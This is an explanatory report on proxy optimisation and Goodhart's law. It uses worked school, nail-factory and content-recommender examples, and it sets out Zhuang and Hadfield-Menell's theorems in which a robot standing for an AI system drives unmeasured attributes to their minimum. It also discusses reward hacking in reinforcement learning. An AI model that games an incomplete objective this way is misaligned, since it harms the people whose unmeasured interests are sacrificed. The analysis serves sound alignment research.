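# Optimising a proxy when part of what matters cannot be measured

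## What does it mean to optimise a proxy that leaves something out?

A proxy is a quantity that someone maximises in place of their real goal, usually because they cannot measure the goal itself. Governments try to raise gross domestic product when they care about welfare, university departments count publications when they care about good research, and people who want to be healthy count their steps. A proxy has some connection with the goal but covers only part of it, and anyone who pursues it hard enough can end up with less of the goal than they started with. Economists discuss this problem as Goodhart's law, and machine-learning researchers discuss it as reward hacking. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, calls it proxy failure and asks under what conditions it happens.

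Suppose an education ministry wants pupils to leave school well educated. It cannot measure how well educated they are, so it sets a standardised test, publishes each school's average score and bases head teachers' pay on it. The score reflects how well pupils know the tested material, but not their curiosity or their ability to make progress on kinds of problem they have never met.

### The parts of the problem

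*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each attribute that somebody cares about. Neth uses the same model. The *measured* attributes are written m and the *unmeasured* ones w, and each letter can stand for many attributes. The school example needs only one of each, with m as command of the tested material and w as everything the test misses.

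The *true utility* u(m, w) gives the value of each state, taking every relevant attribute into account. It therefore determines how much of one attribute is worth giving up for more of another, such as how much curiosity is worth giving up for a better grasp of fractions. The value may be moral, aesthetic or one person's own good. Nobody has to be able to write this function down, and Neth presumes that it is too complicated for that. The *proxy* is the function that the optimiser maximises, and it depends only on m.

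Resources are finite, so the school can reach only some combinations of m and w, which make up the *feasible set*. Some feasible points are wasteful because the school could raise one attribute without lowering the other. The remaining points, where one attribute can rise only if the other falls, form the *Pareto frontier*.

Designers may leave an attribute out of a proxy because it is costly to measure, even when measuring it is possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content to users, whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include revenue and quality in the proxy but leave out diversity and well-being, although they could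 have measured diversity. The reason an attribute is missing makes no difference to the optimisation.

Neth has a numerical example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, and the same numbers fit the school. Suppose that reaching level m costs 2^m units of teaching time, that reaching level w costs 2^w units, and that the school has 20 units:

2^m + 2^w ≤ 20, with m and w both at least 0.

Each further level takes twice as much time as the one before. Going from 2 to 3 takes 4 more units of time, and going from 3 to 4 takes 8. Let true utility be the sum u = m + w. The school does best by splitting its time evenly, 10 units each, which gives m = w = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 and a true utility of about 6.64.

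If the head teacher maximises m alone, w is 0. Level 0 of w still uses one unit (2⁰ = 1), so 19 units remain for the test, and m = log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25. With w at 0, true utility is also about 4.25.

Both points lie on the Pareto frontier. An auditor would find no waste in the second school, since every hour goes to something worth having and no rearrangement would raise w without lowering m. The school's mistake is its choice of point on the frontier, which we can detect only by using the true utility.

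### Two ways to count the loss

How bad 4.25 is depends on what we compare it with. The *shortfall*, which Neth calls ideal proxy loss, is the best achievable true utility minus the true utility reached by maximising the proxy. The *harm*, which Neth calls actual proxy loss, is the true utility at the starting point minus the true utility reached by maximising the proxy. Harm can be negative, which means that maximising the proxy increased true utility.

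Here are both measures for two schools that face the same constraint and the same proxy but start from different places.

| Starting point (m, w) | True utility at the start | True utility after maximising m | Shortfall | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.25 | 2.40 | −0.25 |
| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.25 | 2.40 | 1.75 |

The shortfall is the same in both rows because it does not depend on where the school began, but the harm changes sign. The school at (2, 2) was using only 8 of its 20 units of time. Maximising the test score used the other 12 as well, and m rose by 2.25 while w fell by 2. The school at (3, 3) was already using 16 units, so it had only 4 spare. It gained 1.25 in m and lost 3 in w.

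So optimising a proxy can fall far short of the best outcome and still beat doing nothing. The shortfall is always at least as large as the harm, because the starting point is feasible and so cannot be better than the best outcome. The difference between the shortfall and the harm is the room for improvement at the start, which is about 2.64 for the first school and 0.64 for the second.

A ministry needs to know the harm when deciding whether to abolish the test and leave schools as they were, and the shortfall when deciding whether to pay for something better, such as inspectors who sit in on lessons. Neth's rule for the second decision is that finding and maximising the true utility is better than maximising the proxy whenever the utility given up to do so is less than the shortfall. The shortfall for these schools is 2.40 units of utility, so the ministry should be willing to give up anything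 less than that to find and maximise the true utility.

The size of either loss depends on the unit of utility (multiplying u by ten makes both losses ten times larger), but the sign does not. Several feasible states may also tie for the highest proxy value while differing in true utility, which makes the result of maximising the proxy ambiguous. Neth suggests a worst-case reading for such ties, which takes the tied state with the lowest true utility.

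### Three kinds of proxy

The test score in this example is what Neth calls a *subset proxy*, which depends on some of the attributes that matter and omits the others. This report is about subset proxies, but people also use "proxy" for two other things.

A proxy may contain every relevant attribute and weigh them wrongly. Suppose the ministry did find a way to measure w, but then counted the test double and told schools to maximise 2m + w. The head teacher would spend about 13.3 units of time on the test and 6.7 on everything else, and true utility would come to about 6.47. The shortfall is 0.17, against 2.40 for leaving w out. A bad enough error in the weights does as much damage as an omission, though it takes some doing here: the ministry would have to count the test nineteen times as heavily as the rest before the head teacher drove w all the way down to zero. (The mildness comes from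 the rising cost of each further level and is no general rule.)

The remaining kind is a *correlated proxy*, a quantity that people don't value for itself but that tends to accompany something they do value. A ministry might judge schools by how many library books their pupils borrow, because good readers borrow more. Schools could then raise the figure by sending every child home with books that no one opens. Neth shows that the model can accommodate this case, with true utility depending on one attribute and the proxy on another, but the basic model has no probabilities, so it cannot represent the correlation that made the proxy attractive.

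Real proxies mix these kinds. A test score omits curiosity, and it is also an imperfect sign of the knowledge it is meant to measure. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. Better weights will fix a weighting error, but no choice of weights on m will make a function of m alone depend on w.

### Selection and control

A parent who compares fifty schools by last year's scores and enrols a child at the top one is practising *selection*, which means choosing among options whose unmeasured attributes are already fixed. The parent may still be disappointed, because a high m need not come with a high w, but the choice has not lowered w at any school. The head teacher who cancels the debating society and gives the hours to past exam papers is exercising *control*, which means acting on the world so that the unmeasured attributes change. Neth notes the same contrast within decision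 theory. In Leonard Savage's classic framework, the agent is uncertain about the state of the world and cannot change it, whereas in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model the optimiser changes the state and nothing is uncertain.

This distinction affects how useful old data are. Suppose the ministry has records from before the test carried any stakes, and they show that schools with high scores also tended to have curious pupils. These records describe a *reference distribution*, the spread of options or behaviour before anyone optimised the proxy. We can use them to compute the expected true utility of a school given its score, E[u(m, w) | m], which is the *averaged proxy*. This is close to ideal for the parent, as long as the schools on offer resemble the ones in the records. But it may badly mislead the head teacher, because the schools in the records got high scores through ordinary teaching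 and he is about to get them in a different way.

In practice, selection can turn into control. If thousands of parents choose schools by score every year, head teachers notice, and by the following year the options are no longer fixed. In a more cautious form of control, the ministry lets head teachers make only small changes to a timetable whose results it already knows. The optimiser then stays close to the reference distribution, so the old records remain more useful.

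### Where the idea comes from

Goodhart's law comes from a paper on British monetary policy, "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", which Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, gave at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia published it the following year. Goodhart claimed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities put pressure on it for purposes of control. Radix UK's *Big data* quotes him as saying that he is better known for "a throwaway line in a speech" than for his many serious articles. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, in 1997.

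In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart credits others with turning the line into a serious component of social science, and says it spread because it seemed simpler than the Lucas critique (economist Robert Lucas's argument that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another). He adds that the authorities who set a target also want to claim success, so they may hold back from acting when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the figures. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant have since divided the law into four variants, according to the mechanism that breaks the regularity.

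The psychologist Donald Campbell had reached a similar view from evaluating social programmes. His law, which ASCD's *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction* cites from a 1976 paper, is that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. In one of his cases, a scheme in Texarkana paid outside contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to specific test items. Campbell still thought achievement tests might well be valuable indicators where teachers teach normally and aim at general competence, that is, in the reference distribution.

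ASCD, an association of educators, reports a broader pattern in the United States, where gains on states' high-stakes tests do not appear to carry over to lower-stakes tests. This is decent evidence that scores rose more than learning did. It is not evidence of harm in the sense defined above, since pupils may have learned as much as before, or a little more. To establish harm, we would need to know what happened to the things no test measured.

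On this problem, management scholars often cite Steven Kerr's 1975 article "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B".

Goodhart, Campbell and Kerr were all writing about people who respond to incentives, sometimes dishonestly. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described a more general problem that can arise without people or cheating. In *Of myths and moonshine*, a short comment on the risks of AI, Russell (2014) considered a system that optimises a function of n variables when the objective depends on only k < n of them. He wrote that such a system will often set the remaining variables to extreme values, and that if we care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argued that because objectives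 are difficult to specify completely and correctly, building AI systems around a fixed, known objective will become steadily less tenable.

The school that maximises m shows why the values are extreme. As long as w is above zero, the head teacher can raise the score by taking a little time away from it, and the proxy doesn't penalise the loss, so he stops only when w reaches zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of this for their model, in which every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value if the optimisation converges. Russell's "often" is still needed, because the argument requires the two attributes to compete for the same resources. If curious pupils also did better on the test, and the head teacher had no easier way to raise the score, he would have a reason not to cut the debating society.

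## Why can pushing up a good measure lower the true utility?

A school with spare teaching time can raise its test scores without cutting back its debating society. Once it has used up that time, it can raise scores further only by taking time from something else. The comments under *Constructing Goodhart*, a post by John Wentworth on the web forum LessWrong, contain an example simple enough to show this change step by step. Wentworth was looking for a model in which optimising something close to the real goal gives worse results than not optimising at all, and he found such a model surprisingly hard to build.

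A commenter who signs as Miguel suggested two attributes that add up to the true utility and compete for a limited total. With a small correction from another participant, the problem is to maximise

u = m + w, subject to m² + w² ≤ 2, with m and w both at least 0.

Only m can be measured, so m is the proxy. The feasible set is a quarter disc of radius √2, and its curved edge is the Pareto frontier.

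Suppose we start inside the disc, at m = 0.4 and w = 1.2. The optimiser can raise m without touching w, so each unit of m adds a full unit of true utility. This lasts until m reaches about 0.75, where the path meets the edge. On the edge w equals √(2 − m²), so a small increase in m lowers w by m/w times as much, and true utility changes at the rate

du/dm = 1 − m/w.

True utility rises as long as m is smaller than w, because the gain from raising m is larger than the loss from lowering w. It peaks at 2, where m = w = 1, then falls to √2 ≈ 1.41, where w is zero.

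| m | w | True utility | Change in true utility per unit of m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.40 | 1.20 | 1.60 | +1 (inside the disc) |
| 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.95 | +0.38 (now on the edge) |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.20 | 0.75 | 1.95 | −0.60 |
| 1.40 | 0.20 | 1.60 | −6 |
| 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | falls without bound as w nears 0 |

The shortfall is 0.59, or 29% of the best achievable utility. The harm is 0.19, because utility started at 1.60. Nearly a third of the fall from the peak comes in the last step, where w drops from 0.2 to 0 and m rises by 0.014. Someone who watches only m sees it rise in every row and can't tell that utility peaked at (1, 1).

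### Why anyone trusts the measure

Miguel first wrote the constraint as an equality, m² + w² = 2, which puts every possible state on the edge of the disc. The other participant objected that this left it unclear why m had looked like a good proxy. Inside the disc, raising m while w stays fixed always helps. People can usually tell which way to move a single variable if nothing else changes, even when the objective is complicated. On the edge, raising m also changes w, so that knowledge no longer applies.

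If we draw states uniformly at random from the whole quarter-disc, the correlation between m and true utility is about 0.59. If we draw them evenly along the edge, it is about 0.20. Similarly, the test score is a decent guide to how good schools are when they have varying amounts of slack, but a poor one when they are all fully stretched. Maximising the score uses up the slack, which makes the score a worse guide.

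The equality version still produces a rise and then a fall if m starts below 1. So the objection is about how people choose the proxy, and the mathematics of the fall is the same in both versions.

Miguel also asked what the proxy should be if true utility were the product mw, and suggested, as a general approach, averaging over the unmeasured attribute when its distribution is known. With the product, the best point is still (1, 1), but maximising m loses all of the utility instead of 29% of it. This is because a large m can make up for having no w in a sum but not in a product.

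### Leaving out more attributes

The disc extends to n attributes that matter equally. Let true utility be their sum, and let the sum of their squares be at most n. In the best state, every attribute equals 1 and true utility is n.

Now suppose that only k of the attributes are measured and the proxy is their sum. The optimiser sets the other n − k to zero and splits the whole budget evenly among the k, which brings each of them to √(n/k). True utility is then k × √(n/k) = √(kn), and as a fraction of the best it is

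√(kn) / n = √(k/n).

| Attributes measured | Fraction of the best true utility | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 32% | 68% |
| 1 in 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 in 2 | 71% | 29% |
| 3 in 4 | 87% | 13% |
| 9 in 10 | 95% | 5% |

Because of the square root, measuring only a quarter of the attributes that matter still keeps half of the value, but keeping 90% requires measuring 81% of them.

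These figures depend on both the equal weights and the round edge. If the unmeasured attribute in the two-attribute case mattered three times as much, so that u = m + 3w, maximising m would deliver only 32% of the best utility. If we keep the weights equal but replace the squares with p-th powers, the fraction becomes (k/n) raised to the power 1 − 1/p. With p close to 1, the frontier is almost straight, the attributes exchange at a nearly constant rate, and little is lost. With p = 10, the frontier is close to a square with a slightly rounded corner, so the school could have nearly the maximum of both attributes at once. Maximising m alone then yields 54% of the best utility, because it gives up all of w to raise m only 7% above its level at the best point.

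So a proxy that takes no account of the sacrifice can do most damage where there was least need for a trade-off.

### The same geometry in reinforcement learning

The fraction √(k/n) is also the cosine of the angle between the direction in which the proxy rises fastest and the direction in which true utility rises fastest. For m and m + w, the angle is 45°. In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns a high reward. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses an angle of this kind to explain why reward first rises and then falls.

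A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible descriptions form a solid with flat faces and no dents, and any reward function rises steadily in one direction across it. A program that climbs the proxy reward by the steepest route first moves straight in the proxy's direction. While it stays inside the solid, the true reward is certain to rise if the angle between the proxy and true reward directions is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn and follow that face, and the true reward may then fall.

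Whether the true reward falls depends on a second angle, between the proxy's direction and the line perpendicular to the face. The true reward can start to drop only if this angle is smaller than the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The disc follows the same rule. As m rises along the edge, the perpendicular turns towards the m axis, and at (1, 1), where the angle between them is 45°, true utility stops rising and starts to fall. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that the second angle never grows along the path of steepest ascent, so the risk of a drop increases as the program pushes further.

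They tested how common the drop is in small simulated worlds, such as grids, cliffs and branching trees. In each run they drew two reward functions at random, treated one as the true reward, and blended the two in varying proportions to get ten proxies. Across 30,400 data points, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. This shows that the mechanism is common but not universal. I would not apply the figure to schools or factories, because the proxies were blends of random rewards and did not simply omit attributes. The true reward can also fall from its peak without ending up below where it started.

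Fronsdal (2024) shows in *A Model of Goodhart's Law* that, for any smooth proxy and goal, climbing the proxy in small enough steps also raises the true goal as long as their gradients (directions of steepest increase) are less than 90° apart. In his toy experiment, a small neural network learned from ten noisy data points. The proxy was its accuracy on those points and the goal was its accuracy on new ones. For the first ten passes through the data, the gradients were less than 90° apart and both accuracies improved. Then the angle went past 90° and accuracy on new data got worse. This happened without a fixed budget running out, so a resource limit is only one of the ways the angle can exceed 90°.

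This suggests that a proxy that will be optimised should get the direction of improvement right, even if that makes it somewhat less accurate about levels of utility. The answers to *How does gradient descent interact with Goodhart*, the LessWrong question by Scott Garrabrant that prompted Wentworth's post, offer a little experimental support. Peter Schmidt-Nielsen and another participant used one neural network as the true utility and trained a second on 50 sampled values of it to serve as the proxy. They compared random points with points that they had moved uphill on the proxy. At the same proxy value, the moved points had lower true utility. When they instead trained the proxy to match the slope of the true utility at the sampled points, the moved points had higher true utility. This is weak evidence, since the networks are toys and the write-up is a forum answer.

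### The nail factory

Wentworth's search was difficult partly because simple measurement error doesn't produce the effect. If the proxy is the true value plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, it still makes sense to choose the option with the highest proxy value, because that option will tend to have a high true value as well as favourable noise. In this model, the optimiser has no way to damage something by raising the proxy.

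Wentworth uses a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to their effects and never form a loop. His example is the old story of Soviet nail factories that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because planners judged them by the number they made. The graph starts with the things the factory controls, such as how many machines it runs and the shape of its moulds, and ends with the economic value of the nails. The number of nails, their size and their strength lie in between and determine that value.

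Adding machines affects value only through the number of nails, so a factory that uses the count to decide how many machines to run will decide well. The mould affects both the number of nails and their size. A smaller mould makes more nails from the same steel, but each is less useful. If the factory chooses its mould by the count, it will choose one that is far too small.

In general, a proxy is safe if it lies on every path from the things being adjusted to the value, because the optimiser can then affect the value only through the proxy. The value also has to rise with the proxy, and making more nails might not raise it in a flooded market. If some path bypasses the proxy, as w does in the disc, the optimiser can raise the proxy at the expense of whatever lies on that path.

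Whether a proxy is safe therefore depends on which decisions people use it for. The nail count is a good guide for buying machines but a bad one for choosing moulds. If a ministry lets factories use it for both, they will buy the machines but also choose the small mould.

One participant in the discussion of Garrabrant's question questioned how far such graphs can be taken. He had simulated proxies by picking random points in the middle of a causal graph, or points that correlated strongly with the outcome, and had not learned much from them. People instead choose measures with some understanding of what causes what, and they go wrong by misjudging a link or overlooking a way to change the measure directly. If so, the parallel paths that matter most in practice are missing from the designer's own graph, and checking that graph won't reveal them.

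### Where the optimisation starts

A parallel path makes harm possible. Whether harm follows depends on the state of the factory when the push begins.

Suppose that the factory has 100 kilograms of steel a day, that builders want 5-gram nails, and that someone picked the mould at random. The mould makes 100-gram nails, so the factory produces 1,000 giant nails that no one can use. Judging the factory by the number of nails it makes helps a great deal at first, because shrinking the nails to 5 grams yields 20,000 useful ones. The managers end up with 200,000 useless slivers only if they keep shrinking the nails to half a gram. Wentworth argues that a random mould is as likely to be too big as too small, so the first changes that raise the count are as likely to improve the other attributes as to harm them. A model with random settings will probably show no harm at first.

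In the disc example, maximising m always ends at a true utility of 1.41, so it does harm only if the starting point was better than that. If the start is a random point in the quarter-disc, true utility begins at 1.20 on average, and maximising m raises it in 64% of cases, even when the optimiser goes all the way to the corner. If the start is on the frontier, maximising m lowers true utility unless the start is one of the two corners.

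The result for random starts is less reassuring when there are more attributes, because nearly all of a high-dimensional ball's volume lies close to its surface. With a very large number of attributes, a random start already has about 80% of the best possible true utility, and maximising the proxy improves on it only if the proxy covers more than about 64% of the attributes.

Wentworth expects most real organisations to start on or near the Pareto frontier, rather than at random settings. If a change improves one of a factory's main indicators without worsening the others, everyone agrees to it and it happens quickly. The remaining changes involve trade-offs, such as the one between number and size. The sales and quality departments argue over these until they reach a compromise, which is probably not the best one. This leaves the factory at a somewhat arbitrary point on the frontier.

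From there, any increase in the count must make something else worse. Wentworth says it will definitely harm all the other objectives, which is too strong when there are more than two attributes. Pareto optimality guarantees only that at least one of the others falls, so size could shrink while strength improves. True utility can also rise at first. A factory with a culture of needless perfectionism makes too few nails, and pressure to make more will help it until it passes the best point on the frontier. In the disc, a factory on the edge at m = 0.6 starts with a true utility of 1.88, climbs to 2, returns to 1.88 when m reaches 1.28, and drops below where it started if m rises further.

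I find the argument that organisations sit near the frontier plausible for attributes that somebody tracks. The argument is weaker for attributes nobody measures, since no one may notice a free improvement in them. One commenter asked a related question, about what a system is supposed to be Pareto-optimal with respect to. A factory could have made every free gain in number, size and strength and still have plenty of room for free improvements in worker safety.

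Optimising the proxy can cause harm even when the start is not on the frontier. Neth proposes a weaker condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some unmeasured attribute starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Full optimisation drives the omitted attributes to their minimum in this kind of model, so it always ends in harm when the condition holds. In the disc, the condition covers every start with some w and a true utility above 1.41, including (0.9, 0.9), which is well inside the edge. A ministry can apply the condition without a numerical scale of utility. It only has to judge whether its current schools are better than the best schools that teach only the test.

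If n attributes are equally valued and the status quo holds each at level a, it uses a share a² of the budget and has true utility na. Maximising a proxy that covers k of the attributes yields √(kn), which is higher exactly when k/n is greater than a². The proxy therefore improves on the status quo only if the share of attributes it covers is larger than the share of the budget already in use. For example, a school that uses 80% of its available time, spread evenly over everything that matters, would gain from maximising test scores only if the test covered more than 80% of what matters.

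Even a proxy that includes every attribute and rises with each of them can lead the optimiser to the point on the frontier with the lowest true utility. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that for any point on the frontier of a bounded feasible set, some proxy of this kind has its maximum there. Its example is an automated restaurant whose objective includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but which may still serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. In the disc, the lowest points on the frontier are the two corners, so leaving w out altogether does exactly as much damage as the worst proxy of this kind.

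## When does the loss have no limit?

In the disc example, maximising m never takes true utility below 1.41, because w cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell built a more general model to find out when optimising a proxy can lower true utility without limit. They prove one theorem about where the unmeasured attributes end up and another about how far true utility can fall as a result.

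### The model

The model has a human, who stands for any designer, and a robot, which stands for any AI system acting for the designer. As before, a state of the world is a list of attribute levels, s = (s₁, …, s_L). The human's true utility u(s) is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of one attribute is always better when the others are fixed.

The robot can bring about a state s only if C(s) ≤ 0. The cost function C is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses more resources. Each attribute i has a minimum value bᵢ.

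The human gives the robot a proxy that depends on J of the L attributes, with J < L, and rises with each of them. The robot then moves the world along a continuous path of feasible states until the proxy reaches its highest feasible value. If there is no highest value, the proxy grows without limit. The human knows nothing else about the path. The results therefore hold for any optimisation algorithm, but they don't show how soon a loss will occur.

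The model has no uncertainty, but Neth shows that one way to add probabilities is to read each sᵢ as the expected level of attribute i. The theorems then still hold, as long as true utility depends only on the expected levels and not on, say, how the attributes vary together.

### Omitted attributes fall to their floors

**Theorem 1.** If the robot's path converges to a state s\*, then every attribute that the proxy omits is at its floor in s\*.

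To prove this, suppose some omitted attribute k were above its floor in s\*. Lowering k slightly would leave the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on k, and would reduce the cost, because C is strictly increasing. Since C is continuous, the robot could then use the freed budget to raise some measured attribute slightly. This feasible state would have a higher proxy value than s\*, so s\* would not be the proxy's optimum, and the robot's path would not have ended there.

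True utility does not appear in this proof, and Neth uses this to extend the theorem to correlated proxies. Suppose people value only x, and the robot maximises y because x and y have tended to go together. By the theorem, x still falls to its floor at the optimum, provided that x and y compete for the same budget. This holds however strong the correlation was in the reference distribution.

For the same reason, Theorem 1 does not imply that the outcome is bad. If the omitted attributes take a lot of resources to increase and matter little, the human might also have chosen to leave them at their minimum values.

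### A ranking system with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to the content recommender from the first section. True utility is the sum of the recommender's four attributes (revenue, quality, diversity and well-being). The squares of these attributes can sum to at most 100. This limit represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. True utility reaches its maximum of 20 when every attribute is 5.

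The designers put revenue and quality in the proxy. If the floors are at zero, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and revenue and quality split the budget evenly. Each reaches √50 ≈ 7.07, so true utility ends at about 14.1. The shortfall is 5.9, or 29% of the best achievable utility. This is the same share as in the disc, where the proxy also covered half the attributes.

The harm depends on where the system starts. The paper's example starts with a chronological or random ranking, under which diversity and well-being are high. Suppose both start at 6, while revenue and quality start at 2.

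| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

True utility is back at its starting value when the proxy reaches 14, 99% of its maximum. All of the harm, 1.9 units, comes from the last 1%.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the result for every pair of attributes that the designers might have chosen, and true utility ended below its starting level in every case. They explain this by their second theorem, which concerns losses without limit, but the example does not quite meet that theorem's conditions. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only while the attribute is non-negative. If well-being could go below zero, pushing it from 0 to −3 would use up 9 units of budget, so a robot that maximises revenue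 and quality would stop at zero. The loss is therefore limited, and true utility would end at 14.1 however low the floors were.

The limit disappears if we choose a cost that rises everywhere. Suppose that level s of an attribute costs 2^s, as in the school example, and that the budget is 128. The best state still sets every attribute to 5, at a cost of 32 each, and still gives 20. This is what happens when the robot maximises revenue plus quality:

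| Floor of diversity and well-being | Proxy at its maximum | True utility | Shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 11.95 | 11.95 | 8.05 |
| −5 | 12.00 | 2.00 | 18.00 |
| −10 | 12.00 | −8.00 | 28.00 |
| −50 | 12.00 | −88.00 | 108.00 |

A negative level means a very bad one, as when a community's members spend their time harassing each other. The proxy can never rise above 12, but true utility can fall as far as the floors allow. Lowering both omitted attributes from −5 to −50 raises the proxy by about 0.0014 and lowers true utility by 90 units. The robot lowers them anyway because, by assumption, it takes every available gain in the proxy, however small.

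### The theorem about unlimited loss

To state the general result, we need a term for optimisation that takes true utility down to some level v. Optimisation is *v-costly* if, whenever the proxy converges to its highest feasible value, true utility ends up at or below v. If the proxy only keeps coming back towards that value without settling there, true utility has to keep coming back to v or below. (The paper writes u for the level, which this report uses for the utility function.)

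**Theorem 2.** The set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and u(s) ≥ v is compact for every number v if and only if the following is true. For every number v, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy based on fewer than L attributes, and every attribute k that the proxy omits, there is a number B such that optimisation is v-costly if the floor of k is below B.

A set of points like this is *compact* if it includes its boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. This set includes its boundary because u and C are continuous, so it is compact exactly when changing the world far enough in any direction either exhausts our resources or leads to a state worse than v. This condition depends only on cost and utility, not on the floors.

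The ranking system with doubling costs passes the test. No attribute can exceed 7, because 2⁷ already uses the whole budget of 128. If true utility is at least v, each attribute must be at least v − 21, because the other three add up to at most 21. Every attribute therefore has an upper and a lower limit, so the set is bounded.

Compactness leads to unlimited loss by an argument much like the proof of Theorem 1. We pick any level v, however low, and an omitted attribute k. Compactness guarantees that, if we ignore the floor of k, the feasible states with true utility of at least v include one with the highest proxy value, p. Starting from this state, we can lower k slightly and use the resources this frees to raise a measured attribute, which takes the proxy above p. If the floor of k is low enough to permit this, the proxy's maximum is higher than p. But every feasible state with a proxy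 value above p has true utility below v, so a robot that maximises the proxy must push true utility below v.

For the converse, suppose that compactness fails at some level v. Then there is an infinite sequence of feasible states, all with true utility of at least v, in which some attribute grows or falls without limit. If the attribute grows, a proxy that measures only this attribute can rise forever while true utility keeps returning to at least v. If it falls, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a suitable proxy from all the other attributes. In both cases, there is an incomplete proxy that can be optimised without causing unlimited loss.

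In a simple case from Neth, true utility is 2m + w and the constraint is m + w ≤ 5. Each extra unit of m lowers w by one unit but is worth twice as much, so the trade is always worthwhile. If w has a floor of −100, maximising m gives m = 105 and a true utility of 110, which is also the best achievable.

Some proxies are still unsafe when compactness fails. If w is the attribute we can measure and m has the floor of −100, with everything else in this case unchanged, maximising w yields w = 105, m = −100 and a true utility of −95. Theorem 2 is about all incomplete proxies at once. Without compactness, at least one of them avoids disaster, but the designer may not be able to use that one.

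Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that for any level of utility we name, there is a floor low enough for optimising the proxy to take us below that level. Their introduction makes a broader claim, that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the human arbitrarily worse off, from any starting state. But once the floors are fixed, true utility can never be lower than it is with every attribute at its floor, so the loss has a limit. The loss becomes unlimited only across a series of worlds with lower and lower floors. Only one omitted attribute needs a low floor, and it can be any of them.

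### Diminishing returns

Compactness is hard to check directly for a real problem, so the paper also offers a sufficient condition based on what it calls *sensitivity*. The sensitivity of attribute i is

(∂u/∂sᵢ) ÷ (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is roughly how much true utility we gain by spending one more unit of budget on that attribute. In the ranking example with squares, every attribute adds to true utility at a rate of 1 and to cost at a rate of 2sᵢ, so its sensitivity is 1/(2sᵢ). At the start, revenue has a sensitivity of 0.25 and well-being one of 0.083. Moving a unit of budget from well-being to revenue therefore gains about three times what it loses. At the best state all four sensitivities are 0.1, and no transfer helps. When revenue has reached 7 and well-being has fallen to 1, the same transfer loses seven times what it gains.

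**Proposition 1.** Compactness holds at every level if all three of these conditions are met:

- The sensitivity of each attribute never increases as the attribute rises, and it tends to zero.
- True utility and cost are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
- The marginal cost ∂C/∂sᵢ of every attribute always stays above some fixed positive number.

If the world keeps moving in one direction, some attributes must fall as others rise, because otherwise the cost would eventually exceed the budget. Because sensitivity tends to zero, each unit of budget spent on the rising attributes eventually adds almost no true utility, while each unit taken from the falling attributes removes at least as much as it did at the beginning. The losses therefore outgrow the gains, and true utility falls without limit.

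Economists often assume returns of this kind for ordinary goods, and they are reasonable to expect for attributes such as revenue and diversity within the range people have experienced. The condition is much less obvious for disasters. It requires the hundredth step down in well-being to hurt at least as much, per unit of budget saved, as the first, but a community may be so thoroughly ruined that further ruin makes hardly any difference. The condition is not necessary for compactness, however. The ranking system with doubling costs violates the requirement on marginal cost, because lowering an already very low attribute saves almost nothing, yet compactness holds there.

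### If there is a limit to how bad things can get

This doubt is close to one of Neth's two objections to compactness. Suppose that true utility is bounded below, meaning that it can never fall below some number. If we set v to that number, every state has a true utility of at least v, so the set in Theorem 2 contains every affordable state. That set is never compact, because we can lower an attribute without limit and stay within budget. Compactness therefore excludes every utility function that is bounded below. Neth finds this implausible, since a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He adds that unbounded utilities cause problems in the theory of decisions under uncertainty.

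His counterexample takes the school with 20 units of teaching time, where 2^m + 2^w ≤ 20, and replaces the true utility m + w with

1 / (1 + e^−(m + w)).

This function rises with m + w but always stays between 0 and 1. It ranks the states in the same order as before. The best school still has m = w ≈ 3.32, and the head teacher who maximises the test score still drives w to zero. The proxy fails in the same way although compactness does not hold. (The shortfall is now only 0.013, since both schools are near the top of the scale.)

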